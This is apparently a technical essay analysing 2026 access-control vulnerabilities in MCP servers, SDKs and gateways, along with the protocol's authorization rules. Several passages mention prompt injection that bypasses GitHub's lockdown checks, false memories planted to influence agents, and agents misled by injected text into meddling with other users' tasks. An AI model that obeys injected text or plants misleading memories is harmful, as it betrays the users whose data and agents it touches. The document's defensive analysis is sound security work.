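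Servers keep things between requests to save time, such as an open connection or the result of a slow query. They store each item under a *key* and look it up again when a request with the same key arrives. Write k(r) for the key that the server derives from request r, and p(r) for the principal whose token came with r. If the stored item depends on a user's rights, the server can safely reuse it only if, for any two requests r and s,

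k(r) = k(s) implies p(r) = p(s),

that is, if requests with the same key always come from the same principal. A key that contains the verified user name meets this condition automatically. A session identifier meets it only as long as every session has its own identifier and nobody else presents it. HashiCorp's server for Terraform failed in both respects, in two different modes.

### Terraform: one cache, two flaws

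HashiCorp makes Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers and networks from written configuration. Its MCP server lets agents work with an organisation's Terraform account. When people share one copy of the server, each user sends their own Terraform token with each request, so Terraform can apply that user's rights. The design is sound, but the server can also hold a Terraform token of its own, called a service credential.

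The problem came from how the server reused API clients, the software objects it builds to contact Terraform. Each client holds a user's token. According to HashiCorp's bulletin, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN827* (2026), the server cached these clients by session identifier so that it didn't have to build a new one for every tool call.

The server also had an optional stateless mode, in which the underlying MCP library gave requests no unique session identifiers. The cache stayed on. With Ana and Ben as two customers of such a server, the flaw that the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists as CVE-2026-16498 works as follows:

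1. Ana's request arrives with Ana's token. The server has no stored client, so it builds one with her token and stores it.
2. Ben's request arrives with Ben's token. Nothing in the key distinguishes it from Ana's request, so the server finds the client it built for her.
3. The server passes Ben's request to Terraform through that client, and so with Ana's token.
4. Terraform checks the token, finds it valid and applies Ana's rights.

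Ben sent his own valid token, but the server never used it. If his agent changes a setting, the change applies to Ana's account. This can happen without Ben attacking anything or even knowing that the flaw exists. HashiCorp gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, according to IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026).

In the default, stateful mode, each session had its own identifier, and two customers using the server normally would not share a client. But the server looked up the stored client by the identifier alone, without checking that the token on the current request matched the one in the client. An attacker who obtained Ana's session identifier could therefore act with her Terraform token. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) gives this second flaw, CVE-2026-16496, a severity score of 8.9. Juan Pablo Martinez Kuhn of the security firm Coinspect reported this flaw, and HashiCorp's own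 staff found the one in stateless mode.

In stateless mode, k(r) was the same for different users, and in stateful mode the caller supplied it and the server didn't check it. Adding the current request's token to the key would satisfy the condition above in both modes, though the server would occasionally have to rebuild a client because a user's token had changed.

HashiCorp fixed both flaws in version 1.1.0. For operators who couldn't upgrade at once, IBM advised dealing with the stateless flaw by returning to stateful mode or limiting the server to a single trusted tenant. Stateful mode has the other flaw, which is the lesser risk but still requires keeping session identifiers secret. HashiCorp's bulletin lists affected versions starting at 0.2.1, while IBM's starts at 0.3.0.

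A day later HashiCorp disclosed the same kind of flaw in its server for Consul, a tool that helps programs on a network find one another. That server also cached authenticated clients for each session, and in stateless mode it could use one customer's token for another customer's request. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-24* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-16326, fixed in version 0.1.4.

### Flaws in the official libraries

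A mix-up in one of MCP's software development kits (SDKs) can reach any server built on it.

Like the Terraform server's stateful mode, the official Python SDK found a session by its identifier and handled the request there without checking that the token belonged to the principal who had opened the session. According to the maintainers' advisory in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), this flaw, CVE-2026-52869, had been in the older of the SDK's two HTTP transports since the first release and in the newer one since version 1.8.0. With the newer transport, an intruder could also read the reply. Identifiers were random, so an intruder needed to find one in a log or on the network. The behaviour was publicly known, since Alexander's proposal, begun in March, describes it and points to a public report.

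Since version 1.27.2, the SDK has recorded who opened each session and responds to anyone else as though the session did not exist. It always compares the OAuth client, the application that obtained the token, but it compares the individual user only if the server's own token-checking code supplies the user's identity. Without that identity, the SDK treats Ana and Ben as one principal if they use the same hosted AI application. The maintainers tell operators in this position to supply it. In the notation above, p(r) has to stand for the person rather than the application, or the condition can hold while Ana still gets into Ben's session.

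A second Python flaw, CVE-2026-52870, involved *tasks*, an experimental feature for long-running work. A client starts a task, gets an identifier and comes back later for the result. The SDK's default code didn't record which session had created a task, so any client could read or cancel another client's tasks. Clients could get the identifiers without having to guess them, because the request that lists tasks returned everyone's. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3481* (2026) adds that if a task had a question waiting for its owner, another client could collect it first, and the owner would never receive it. The flaw affected only servers that had switched the feature on, in versions from 1.23.0. Version 1.27.2 restricts each session to its own tasks, although anyone who knows a task's identifier can still reach it if the developer chose that identifier by hand.

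In the TypeScript SDK, the answers themselves went astray. MCP clients number their requests so that they can match each answer to its question, and the standard client starts counting at 0. The server notes which connection each number came from. If a developer used one transport object, the part of the SDK that handles connections, for several clients at once, their numbers collided:

| Event | Connection noted for answer 0 |
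|---|---|
| Ana's client sends request 0 | Ana's |
| Ben's client sends request 0 | Ben's |
| Ana's invoices are ready | Ben's, so Ben gets them |

The server may have identified Ana correctly, used her login and fetched the right three rows. The key was the message number, which is unique within one client but not across clients. Requests collide only when they are in progress at the same time, so a developer who tests with one user never sees the problem.

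The advisory reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) covers a related fault under the same number, CVE-2026-25536. If several clients shared one server object, the object kept only the most recent connection, so progress reports or questions meant for one user could go to another. Creating a new server object and a new transport for each request or session avoids both problems.

Version 1.26.0 of the SDK, released in February 2026, returns an error on the second request if a developer reuses a stateless transport. Previously, the server kept running and sometimes sent answers to the wrong person. The error is useful because it exposes the fault before one customer receives another's data. However, servers get this protection only after they update the SDK. Two months later, GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) recorded that mcp-handler, a package built on the SDK, had accepted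 the vulnerable versions until its own release 1.1.0.

### The first user's client and the operator's key

GitHub's official MCP server had a cache that effectively had no key. In its optional lockdown mode, the server checks whether text in a repository comes from someone trustworthy before passing it to the model. It does this by looking up facts such as whether the repository is private and who can change it. According to the advisory in Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, the server created one object for these lookups when the first user arrived, using that user's credentials, and used the same object for everyone until the process stopped. It built a client for each later user but silently discarded it.

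If Ana came first, the server used her access to assess Ben's repositories. A wrong result can let unsanitised text from an untrusted outsider reach Ben's model, which removes a defence against the kind of prompt injection in the Supabase demonstration. The flaw doesn't give Ben access to Ana's files, and the advisory rates it as medium. The shared object also relied on Ana's token for everyone, so once the token expired or she revoked it, the checks failed for all users until someone restarted the server. *CVE-2026-48529 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the affected versions as 0.22.0 up to the fix in 1.1.2.

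n8n-MCP, a server for the workflow automation tool n8n, went wrong when information was missing. In its multi-tenant mode, each customer sends two headers with every request, one with the address of their n8n system and one with the key to it. If a request left out either header, the server used the address and key of the company that ran it. A customer whose request should have failed thus got into the operator's own system. To allow a request when the information needed to judge it is missing is to *fail open*.

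Corgea's *n8n-MCP* includes the maintainer's advisory on this flaw, CVE-2026-45707. A customer could read and change the operator's workflows, run histories and stored tables, and see details of stored credentials. The operator's key typically gave broad access, because keys in n8n's free edition have no scopes by default. In some configurations, the customer could then run programs on the operator's system.

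The fix keeps the fallback for servers that one person runs for their own use, where it makes sense because the operator and user are the same. In multi-tenant mode, version 2.51.2 rejects requests without the headers before any other code handles them. It also never builds a client from the operator's credentials, which is the stronger protection because it still works if a route into the server skips the header check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45707* (2026) dates the record to 18 May. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54052* (2026) reports another flaw in the same server two months later, this time a failure to separate stored workflow backups by tenant.

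### MCP without sessions

The MCP project released a new version of the protocol on 28 July 2026, the same day HashiCorp published its Terraform bulletin. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions and the `Mcp-Session-Id` header first. The new version also removes the `initialize` step, and each request now carries the details that the client used to send once at the start.

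Security was not the main reason. Alexander argues that server authors could not rely on sessions because session lifetimes varied from client to client, and that clients had to fetch the tool list again for each session in case it had changed. A session also allowed only one of everything, so no division into sessions would let several subagents share a shopping basket while each used its own browser.

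Few servers depended on sessions. Alexander reports a survey that used a language model to classify the code of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. It found that 90% did not use the session identifier, and most of the rest used it only for routing or setup. About 2.5% stored application data under it, and 0.5% tied login data to it. Those 30 or so servers are the ones where a migration mistake could mix up users. However, the survey counts code repositories, so a server with thousands of customers has the same weight as a hobby project.

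The effect on the published flaws is uneven.

| Flaw | What the server went by | Under the sessionless protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform, stateful mode | Session identifier alone | Gone in this form |
| Terraform and Consul, stateless mode | Session identifier that wasn't unique | Remains possible |
| Python SDK, sessions | Session identifier alone | Gone in this form |
| Python SDK, tasks | Task identifier alone | No more listing, but access by identifier needs a check |
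| TypeScript SDK | Message number or latest connection | Remains possible if code reuses the objects |
| GitHub | First user's client | Remains possible |
| n8n-MCP | Operator's key when headers were missing | Remains possible |
| Asana | Not published | Unknown |

The stateless Terraform flaw is the most important one for anyone migrating a server. All but one of the official SDKs already had a stateless mode, and the new protocol makes it the only mode. Moving to the new version fixes the other Terraform flaw but makes this one easier to introduce, because a developer who overlooks a cache keyed on session identifiers may recreate the conditions of CVE-2026-16498, with every request looking up the same entry.

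Servers still need to keep state between calls. The recommended way is to use an *explicit handle*, an identifier that one tool returns and the model passes to later tools as an ordinary argument. The accounting company might offer a tool `create_report` that returns the handle `rpt_8c21f0`, and another, `get_report`, that takes it. If `get_report` looks up the report by the handle alone, Ben can read Ana's report by sending her handle with his own valid token. This is the same flaw as in the Python SDK's sessions, but it is in the company's code.

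A handle is also easier to obtain than a session identifier. The session identifier sat in a header that the model didn't see, but handles appear in the conversation, and from there they get into chat logs, instructions to subagents and text that people copy to colleagues. Alexander acknowledges this, writes that "Possession is not authorization", and says the server should check the handle together with the caller's identity on every call. Google document links work this way. The link identifies the document, and the reader's account determines whether it opens.

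Models can also miscopy a handle. If the company numbers its reports 1043, 1044 and so on, a miscopied handle can return another customer's report unless the server checks who is asking. Long, random handles avoid this because a miscopied one returns an error.

None of this guidance is binding. The protocol does not define handles. A handle is a string that appears in a result and later in an argument, so neither a client nor a generic compliance check can tell whether the server verifies its owner. The network security company Akamai concludes that the revision ends session hijacking at the protocol level but leaves developers to build the critical security boundaries themselves. That seems right, although developers already had to do much of this work. A server without authentication has no owner to check, so the handle is the only protection. Alexander recommends giving such handles at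 least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime.

The maintainers dealt with one such case by moving tasks to an optional extension, in which a client gets a handle for each task but can no longer request a list of tasks. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains that it removed the list because nobody could limit it safely without sessions. A server that authenticates its callers could limit the list by user, but authorization is optional in MCP, and a server without it can't tell which user is calling.

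In the new version, caching can also cause mix-ups. Servers can now label lists and resource contents with how long they stay fresh and whether a client may share them between users. If the accounting server mistakenly labels Ana's invoices as shareable, a gateway that serves both companies could store them and give them to Ben. The accounting server would have no record of Ben's request because it would never receive it.

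Some servers will also keep using sessions for a while. In *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, Vaswani (2026) rewrites a session-based server for the new protocol. When developers use the new TypeScript SDK in the standard way, it creates a new server object for every request, which prevents the reuse behind CVE-2026-25536. It can also answer older clients without a session. But an operator whose older clients need sessions has to run the old code alongside the new, and the old code needs the SDK fixes for as long as it runs.

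## Checks that one route makes and another leaves out

An operator who runs old and new code side by side has two routes to the same data and must enforce the access rules on both. A company that adds an MCP server to an existing application has the same problem. Its customers could already reach their records through web pages, and often through an API. The MCP server adds another route, which needs its own checks.

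*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, *complete mediation*, is that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It also casts doubt on any design that saves time by remembering an earlier decision, since the person's authority may have changed. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each object, with a guarded door. In those terms, a new interface to the object is a second door and needs a guard too.

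Suppose the accounting service has no row-level security, and its web application enforces the company rule itself. A developer then adds an MCP tool that fetches a single invoice by number:

```python
def invoice_page(user, number):
    invoice = load(number)
    if invoice.company != user.company:
        raise Forbidden()
    return invoice

def get_invoice_tool(user, number):
    return load(number)
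```

The web page won't show Ana invoice 102, but the tool will, because it receives her identity and never uses it. Fixes for mixed-up sessions and caches wouldn't help, because the server isn't treating her request as Ben's.

The developer could copy the missing comparison into the tool, but it would be safer to put it in `load`, so that every route to an invoice includes it, or in a database row policy, provided the server passes the user's identity to the database. The choice hardly matters with one tool, but an application with 20 operations and two interfaces needs 40 checks if each interface does its own, and 20 if they share them. If developers forget one check in fifty, at random, the chance that all of them are in place is 0.98⁴⁰, about 45%, with separate checks and 0.98²⁰, about 67%, with shared ones. Real omissions aren't random, because a developer who has never heard of a rule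 will leave it out of every tool.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought that finding a missing check required line-by-line inspection, because normal use seldom includes attempts at improper access. Such inspection is practical only if the design is small and simple.

### An agent interface beside an older one

NocoDB lets people work with a database much as they would with a spreadsheet. Users can create API tokens for scripts and MCP tokens for agents, and separate code manages each kind. According to the maintainers' advisory in Corgea's *NocoDB Missing Ownership Validation in MCP Token Operations*, the code for API tokens checked that a token belonged to the user who was asking. The code for MCP tokens did not check this when a user read, regenerated or deleted one. Anyone with the Creator role in a base, which is a collection of tables, could therefore do all three to a colleague's MCP token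 if they had its identifier. GitLab's record, *CVE-2026-28361*, dates from March 2026.

The maintainers call the impact limited and see disruption as the main risk, because an agent stops working when somebody deletes or regenerates its token. Reading a colleague's token matters more for access boundaries, because whoever holds it can presumably make requests with that colleague's rights. A Creator may gain little from this, though, since they already have wide rights in the base.

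A second omission in NocoDB had a wider reach but a lower severity score. The MCP tool for reading attachments took a file path from the caller and fetched the file from shared storage without checking who owned it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-47388* (2026), someone with a low-privilege MCP token who knew a file's path could read attachments from other bases and workspaces. Corgea's *NocoDB* reports that the tool now looks up the path in a table of file references and requires a current entry for the caller's own base. NocoDB's database therefore held the information needed for the check, but the tool had read files directly from storage without consulting it.

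The service mcp-memory-service stores notes for AI applications so that an agent can later recall what it learned. Programs can use it through an ordinary REST web API or through an MCP endpoint. The REST routes that change memories require a token with write scope. OSV's *CVE-2026-49291* (2026) explains that the MCP endpoint required only read scope for every request, even for calls to the tools that store and delete memories. In the tests in Corgea's *mcp-memory-service*, the REST route refused a read-only token with status code 403, but the MCP endpoint accepted the same token and stored a memory.

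The MCP endpoint did check the token, but only when the request arrived, before looking at which tool the caller wanted. It then passed the tool's name and arguments to a handler without the user's identity, so the handler had no way to decide what that user was allowed to do. As a result, a client meant to have read-only access could plant false memories that influence agents later, and could delete real ones if it knew the hashes that identify them.

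The fix described in NewReleases' *doobidoo/mcp-memory-service v10.65.3* adds a list of tools that write and a scope check before any of them runs. The maintainers also added four regression tests. Going by this description, if a developer adds a tool that changes data and forgets to list it, read scope will be enough to call it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *fail-safe defaults* suggests listing the tools that are safe with read scope and requiring write scope for everything else. If a developer then forgot to list a safe tool, users with read scope would be refused access to it and would soon complain.

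Less is public about the cause of the flaw at runZero, whose platform inventories the devices on its customers' networks. Beardsley (2026), in *runZero Platform MCP endpoint information leak*, reports that an authorised user could query the MCP endpoints and get confidential asset records from an organisation they had no right to view. The user needed high privileges and probably had little control over which records came back. The company found the flaw, CVE-2026-5382, in a routine code review on 6 February 2026, fixed it the same day and published the advisory in April.

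runZero disclosed another flaw on the same day in April. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5374* (2026) describes how MCP agents could get information about assets and about fixing problems from outside the organisation they had access to. Release 4.0.260202.0 fixed this flaw, and 4.0.260206.0 fixed the one Beardsley describes. If the numbers encode dates, as they seem to, runZero fixed two very similar faults within four days. One would expect this if each endpoint checked the organisation separately, but the published descriptions don't identify the faulty code.

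### Different routes through one server

A single server can also check access on one of its routes and not on another. Kubernetes is a system for running programs across a cluster of machines, and mcp-server-kubernetes lets agents manage such a cluster. Operators could restrict the server to read-only tools, non-destructive tools, or a list of their choice, and the documentation presented these settings as access controls. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), the server applied them when a client requested the list of tools but ignored them when a client called a tool. In read-only mode, for example, the delete tool was missing from the list but still ran when a client called it.

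An operator watching a well-behaved agent will never see this, since the model chooses from the list the server returns. But a client can learn a tool's name elsewhere. The project is open source, so the names are public, and a model might come across one in an old conversation or in text from a stranger. Tailoring the list to the caller's permissions, as MCP allows, doesn't control access, but it is still useful because it reduces pointless attempts.

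The advisory in Corgea's *MCP Server Kubernetes* adds that the damage depended on the rights of the Kubernetes account the server used. If the account had administrator rights over the cluster, which is common in development and staging systems, any client that could reach the server could take over the cluster. Operators could require a token to connect, but anyone who connected could call every tool. The server now applies the same filter at the start of each call as it does to the list of tools.

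Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases checked a token's scopes under only some versions of the protocol. An operator can specify which scopes each tool requires, so that a token for reading can't run an administrative tool. The server had a separate handler for each protocol version. NVD's *CVE-2026-11719* (2026) records that the handler for the November 2025 version enforced the scopes, but the handlers for three older versions did not. The client states the version in its request, so a client with any valid token could avoid the check by stating one of those older versions. If a request stated no version, the server used the oldest handler.

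That default is sensible for compatibility, because a request without a version number may well come from an old client. But it is wrong for security, because the requests that gave the server the least information got the least checking. Google rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10 under the newest version of the standard scoring system, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-11719* (2026) gives 8.1 under an older one. The protocol changed again in July 2026, so maintainers of a server that supports old and new clients now have to keep the checks consistent across one more version.

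Grackle, a system for running AI agents, had inconsistent access checks across its tools. Its MCP server accepts both full-access keys and *scoped tokens*, which PkgStats describes as giving limited access to agents working on a specific task. Each tool must check for itself whether an agent with a scoped token may use the task, session or workspace named in the call.

According to GitLab's *GHSA-647h-p824-99w7* (March 2026), two tools for searching and reading a shared knowledge store didn't check whether an agent belonged to the workspace it named, so an agent in one workspace could read another's data. A tool for adding to the store, in the same source file, ignored any workspace a scoped agent named and used the agent's own. Whoever wrote that tool evidently understood the rule that the other two failed to follow.

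After Grackle repaired the two tools, an audit found others that needed repair, which GitLab's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw* (2026) reported on 2 July. Several tools that change data lacked a check that similar tools made, so an agent could interfere with tasks and sessions that weren't its own. An agent might do this if its owner was malicious or if it had read a prompt injection.

The MCP server sends every request to Grackle's backend with the full-access key, and the backend doesn't check on whose behalf the request comes, so if a tool doesn't check access itself, nothing else does. According to OffSeq's *GHSA-f9ff-5x35-7gfw*, a machine-written summary of the advisory, the recommended fix is a single check in the code that receives all tool calls. It would refuse a call unless the task or session was the agent's own or descended from it. This seems right, since Grackle had already tried fixing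 individual tools in March.

### Copies that the layer keeps

Even a backend that checks every request can't protect a copy stored somewhere else. Before updating a workflow, n8n-MCP, the server that once fell back on its operator's key when headers were missing, saves a copy in its own database. In multi-tenant mode, customers sharing a server had their copies stored in the same database, and the server did not separate them. Any authenticated customer could read or delete the others' copies, according to the maintainers' advisory for CVE-2026-54052, which Corgea reproduces.

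Suppose companies A and B both use the server, and Ana works for company A. She has no key to company B's n8n system, so it would reject her request to open a workflow there. But the shared database holds a copy of that workflow from before its last update, and n8n doesn't control who can read the copy. If company B had just removed a secret from the workflow, the copy would still contain it until the server deleted old backups.

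A copy of the workflow includes the full definition of each step, which may contain the authorization headers that the step sends to other services. Someone who reads such a header might get into a system unconnected to n8n-MCP.

The fixed version keeps each customer's copies separate, and upgrading to it deletes old copies that have no customer attached. For operators who couldn't upgrade, the maintainers suggested running a separate server and database for each customer, or switching off the tool that gives access to the copies. Switching off the tool helps only if the server refuses calls to it as well as hiding it, which operators of the Kubernetes server could not assume. The maintainers state that switching it off does block this route to the copies.

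A smaller gap, CVE-2026-55608, remained. A server with only one customer stores its copies under a default label, which does no harm while there are no other customers. According to OSV's *GHSA-2cf7-hpwf-47h9* (2026), if the operator later switched the server to multi-tenant mode, a customer could under certain conditions read or delete copies still under that label. The fix requires complete customer details in multi-tenant mode and denies access to all copies when the server can't identify the customer making the request.

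### Obot's gateway

An organisation with many MCP servers may put a *gateway* in front of them, a shared layer that agents use to connect to them. Obot, which makes one, considers a strong central gateway an important part of AI governance. A gateway could make complete mediation easier, because one piece of code can check access to every server, but a mistake in that code can expose all of them.

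Administrators use Obot's access control rules to grant particular servers to particular groups. GitLab's *GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp* (2026) records that the route agents use to connect did not enforce these rules. Any signed-in user with a server's identifier could connect to that server and call its tools. The web interface did hide servers from people without access, so an administrator who tested the rules by logging in as an ordinary user would have thought they worked.

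When a user signed in to Obot through OAuth, one check correctly determined whether that user could access the server, according to the advisory in Corgea's *Obot has an authorization bypass in /mcp-connect/{id}*. Another check, intended for the web interface, then wrongly granted access. One approval was evidently enough, so the correct refusal had no effect. If a system accepts approval from any of several checks, each added check is another chance for a mistake to let someone in. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend a lock that needs two keys where feasible, so that one mistake isn't enough to open it.

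In the advisory's example, an administrator gives two people in human resources access to a personnel system. Other employees could have reached it too, with whatever rights Obot's stored account had, which might include changing employees' records as well as reading them.

### The backend's rule or the layer's own

Not all of these flaws are losses of an access boundary in the sense of L(u) ⊆ D(u), because some of the rules existed only in the layer. Write S(u) for everything that the layer's own settings and documentation allow user u to do. The layer keeps its own limits when

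L(u) ⊆ S(u).

Two engineers might use the Kubernetes server in read-only mode, one with a personal Kubernetes account that can delete programs from the cluster and the other with an account that can only read. The flaw broke the server's own limit for both, since neither should have been able to delete anything through the server. It broke the backend's boundary only for the engineer with the read-only account. Similarly, MCP Toolbox's scopes exist only in the server's configuration, so whether a caller also crossed the database's boundary depends on what that person could have done in the database directly.

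The NocoDB attachments, mcp-memory-service and both runZero flaws are clearer cases, because the application itself had a rule about who could read or change the data, and the MCP route let people break it. NocoDB's MCP tokens are harder to classify. They exist only for the agent interface, so no older rule covered them, and the developers didn't extend their rule for API tokens to them. It would be a boundary loss in the strict sense if Ana used Ben's token to read something she wasn't allowed to see.

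The definition is of little use for Grackle because a scoped agent has no access of its own to the backend. D(agent) is therefore empty, and even the calls that Grackle is meant to allow fall outside it, so S(agent) is the only limit worth testing.

n8n-MCP's copies divide by action. When Ana reads company B's workflow, she gets information that n8n would have refused her, wherever the server happened to store it. When she deletes a copy, she breaks only the layer's rule, since n8n has no rules about copies that it doesn't hold. Obot's grants are also the layer's own, but an employee with no account in the personnel system crosses that system's boundary too. Repairing the grants doesn't fully restore it, because permitted users still work through Obot's stored account.

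Another flaw in NocoDB broke a token's limit without crossing any user's boundary. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-46549* (2026), a user could issue an OAuth token for MCP only, but NocoDB gave it the user's full permissions on every other route. Ana could already do everything that such a token allowed, so L(Ana) stayed inside D(Ana). But she had given the token to an agent expecting it to work only for MCP. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46549* (2026), NocoDB fixed this in version 2026.04.1.

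The severity scores below all use version 3.1 of the scoring system.

| Flaw | Whose limit failed | Severity | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NocoDB, MCP tokens | Backend's, for a new kind of object | 6.3 | 0.301.3 | GitLab |
| NocoDB, attachments | Backend's | 3.1 | 2026.05.1 | GitLab |
| NocoDB, OAuth tokens | The token's own | 2.0 | 2026.04.1 | GitLab, OSV |
| mcp-memory-service | Backend's | 8.1 | 10.65.3 | OSV |
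| runZero, CVE-2026-5382 | Backend's | 3.0 | 4.0.260206.0 | Beardsley |
| runZero, CVE-2026-5374 | Backend's | 5.8 | 4.0.260202.0 | GCVE |
| mcp-server-kubernetes | Layer's, and the backend's for some users | 8.8 | 3.6.0 | GitLab |
| MCP Toolbox | Layer's, and the backend's for some users | 8.1 | 1.4.0 | GitLab |
| Grackle, March | Layer's | 9.6 | 0.70.2 | GitLab |
| Grackle, July | Layer's | 8.8 | No fix listed by 12 July | GitLab |
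| n8n-MCP, all customers' copies | Backend's for reading, layer's for deleting | 9.9 | 2.56.1 | Corgea |
| n8n-MCP, default copies | Backend's for reading, layer's for deleting | 4.2 | 2.57.4 | OSV |
| Obot | Layer's, and the backend's for some users | 9.6 | 0.21.1 | GitLab |

The scores are a poor guide to whether a layer lost a backend's boundary. Three of the four clearest losses score below 6, while failures of limits that belonged mainly to the layer score above 8. The scores depend on how hard an attack is, what access the attacker needs first, and how much the attacker could read, change or disrupt, but not on whether the broken rule belonged to the backend or the layer.

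Scorers also treat similar preconditions differently. An intruder had to know an identifier or a file path to exploit the flaws in NocoDB's tokens, NocoDB's attachments and Obot. Scorers rated the attack as difficult for the attachments but easy for the tokens and Obot. Identifiers and paths often appear in links and logs, so a score of 3.1 offers little reassurance to an operator who stores confidential files in NocoDB.

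## What agent protocols say about authentication and authorization

NocoDB, Grackle and Obot each wrote their own access rules and left gaps in them. A protocol they all use could set some of these rules once for everyone. MCP does this between the client and the MCP server, but between the server and the backend it has one firm prohibition and few other rules.

### From no rules to optional rules

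According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification" in the protocol's first version, dated 5 November 2024, and clients and servers could agree on their own methods.

In March 2025, MCP added an optional authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft that consolidates the OAuth standards. In the project's main example, the MCP server also issued the tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025), so a developer who only wanted to offer a list of invoices might have had to build a login service too. The June revision separated the two jobs. Parecki (2025), who worked on the change, explained that a dedicated authorization server now signs users in and issues the tokens, and the MCP server only has to check them. The revision also required clients to name the server they want a token for.

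In November 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) project let clients request more scopes when needed and let servers send users to a web page to grant access to another service. The July 2026 version removed sessions and required clients to check which authorization server had answered them and to keep each server's credentials separate. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorization in that version. All six concern the client, the MCP server and the authorization server, and none concerns the step from the MCP server to the backend.

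Authorization is still optional in MCP. Its documents use capitalised keywords to show how strong a rule is: MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation that an implementer may depart from with good reason, and MAY for a free choice. A server that has authorization and communicates over HTTP SHOULD follow MCP's authorization rules, so "must" below applies to servers whose developers have chosen to follow them.

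### How a client gets a token for one server

Suppose the accounting company's MCP server has the address `https://mcp.accounts.example`, and Ana's AI application connects to it for the first time. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, this is what happens:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with status code 401 and gives the address of a short description of itself. It should also name the scopes that the request needs, here `invoices:read`.
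2. The client reads the description, which lists the authorization servers that issue tokens for this MCP server. It picks one and records that server's identifier, known as the *issuer*.
3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server. The preferred way is to use a web address as its name, with a description of the client at that address.
4. The client makes up a random secret. It opens Ana's browser at the authorization server and sends along a hash of the secret, the scopes it wants, and a `resource` parameter with the address of the invoice server.
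5. Ana signs in and approves. The authorization server sends a code back through her browser, normally together with its issuer identifier.
6. The client compares that identifier with the one it recorded, and stops if they differ. Otherwise it trades the code and the secret for an access token, naming the invoice server again.
7. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the invoice server.

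A person who intercepts the code on its way through the browser can't redeem it without the secret. Ana's application may deal with a dozen authorization servers, one of which might be dishonest. Without the issuer check, the application could send that server a code that an honest one had issued.

The permissions on Ana's token can grow later. When the server refuses a call for lack of a scope, it should name the missing one. The client then asks for a new token that covers the new scope and the ones it requested before, so that Ana doesn't lose permissions she still needs. The rules have no step for dropping a scope once the task that needed it is done. An agent that works for weeks on many tasks may therefore end up with a token that covers far more than its current task needs.

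### Why the server checks the audience

With the expiry date left out, the contents of Ana's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.accounts.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://mcp.accounts.example",
  "scope": "invoices:read"
}
```

The `aud` entry is the audience, which comes from the `resource` parameter in the client's request. The invoice server must check this entry and reject any token that wasn't meant for it.

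Suppose Ana also uses a meeting-notes server that belongs to another company and accepts tokens from the same authorization server. Her client sends the notes server a token with that server's address under `aud`. An invoice server that checked only that the token was genuine and named Ana would accept it too. The notes company, or anyone who broke into its systems, could then use the token to read company A's invoices.

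The check depends partly on the authorization server. Clients must send the `resource` parameter even if the authorization server ignores it. If it does, the token may not contain a usable audience, and the MCP server has to verify some other way that it is the intended recipient.

A company can also use audiences to separate its customers. The Model Context Protocol project's list of valid server addresses includes one whose path identifies an individual server. The accounting company could give companies A and B separate addresses, connect each address only to that company's data, and have the authorization server issue tokens for A's address only to A's staff. Ben's token would then fail at company A's address, but Ana's token would still give access to everything there.

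### Why the server may not forward Ana's token

MCP servers "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens" than those for their own use, and they must not pass a client's token on to another service, which developers call *token passthrough*.

Suppose the accounting service's backend is a web API that accepts access tokens, and the invoice server forwards Ana's token to it. This seems to fix the failures with `invoice_server`. The token identifies Ana, so the API applies her rights and returns invoices 101, 103 and 105.

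One of the two services has to accept a token intended for the other. If the API accepts tokens for the invoice server, Ana's client can call the API directly and bypass any limit that only the invoice server enforces, such as a cap on the number of requests or a restriction to certain reports. If instead the client gets a token for the API and sends it to the invoice server, anyone who breaks into the invoice server can steal such tokens and use them to call the API directly.

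The logs also become misleading. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that the backend's log may show requests that seem to come from a different source, with no sign of the MCP server that forwarded them. The MCP server may be unable to read a token that another service's authorization server issued, in which case it can't tell its own callers apart. An investigator tracing how company A's figures got out would have two logs, neither of which shows the whole path. *Security Best Practices* also argues that a server that only forwards requests now may need its own access checks later, and that these are easier to add if it has had its own tokens from the start.

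The ban is sound, but it can weaken access boundaries because it rules out the simplest way of getting Ana's identity to the backend without requiring the developer to use another. Safe alternatives exist, such as exchanging her token for a new one that still identifies her, but a developer in a hurry may fall back on `invoice_server`.

### Whose authority the next credential carries

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that calls an upstream API "may act as an OAuth client", and the token it uses there is "a separate token, issued by the upstream authorization server".

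This settles who issues the token but not whose authority it carries. OAuth lets a program get a token on behalf of a user or on its own behalf, and either kind of token would comply. The two sentences don't mention rows, files or other objects. They also don't cover `invoice_server`, because a database password isn't an access token.

Two broader requirements come closer to covering the case where Ana receives company B's invoices. Servers must "take all necessary steps to ensure no data is returned to unauthorized parties", and the Model Context Protocol's rules on tools also require them to "implement proper access controls". Giving Ana those invoices surely breaks both requirements. But the rules define neither "unauthorized" nor "proper", so a developer who thinks a valid token makes Ana authorized can read them and see no need to change anything.

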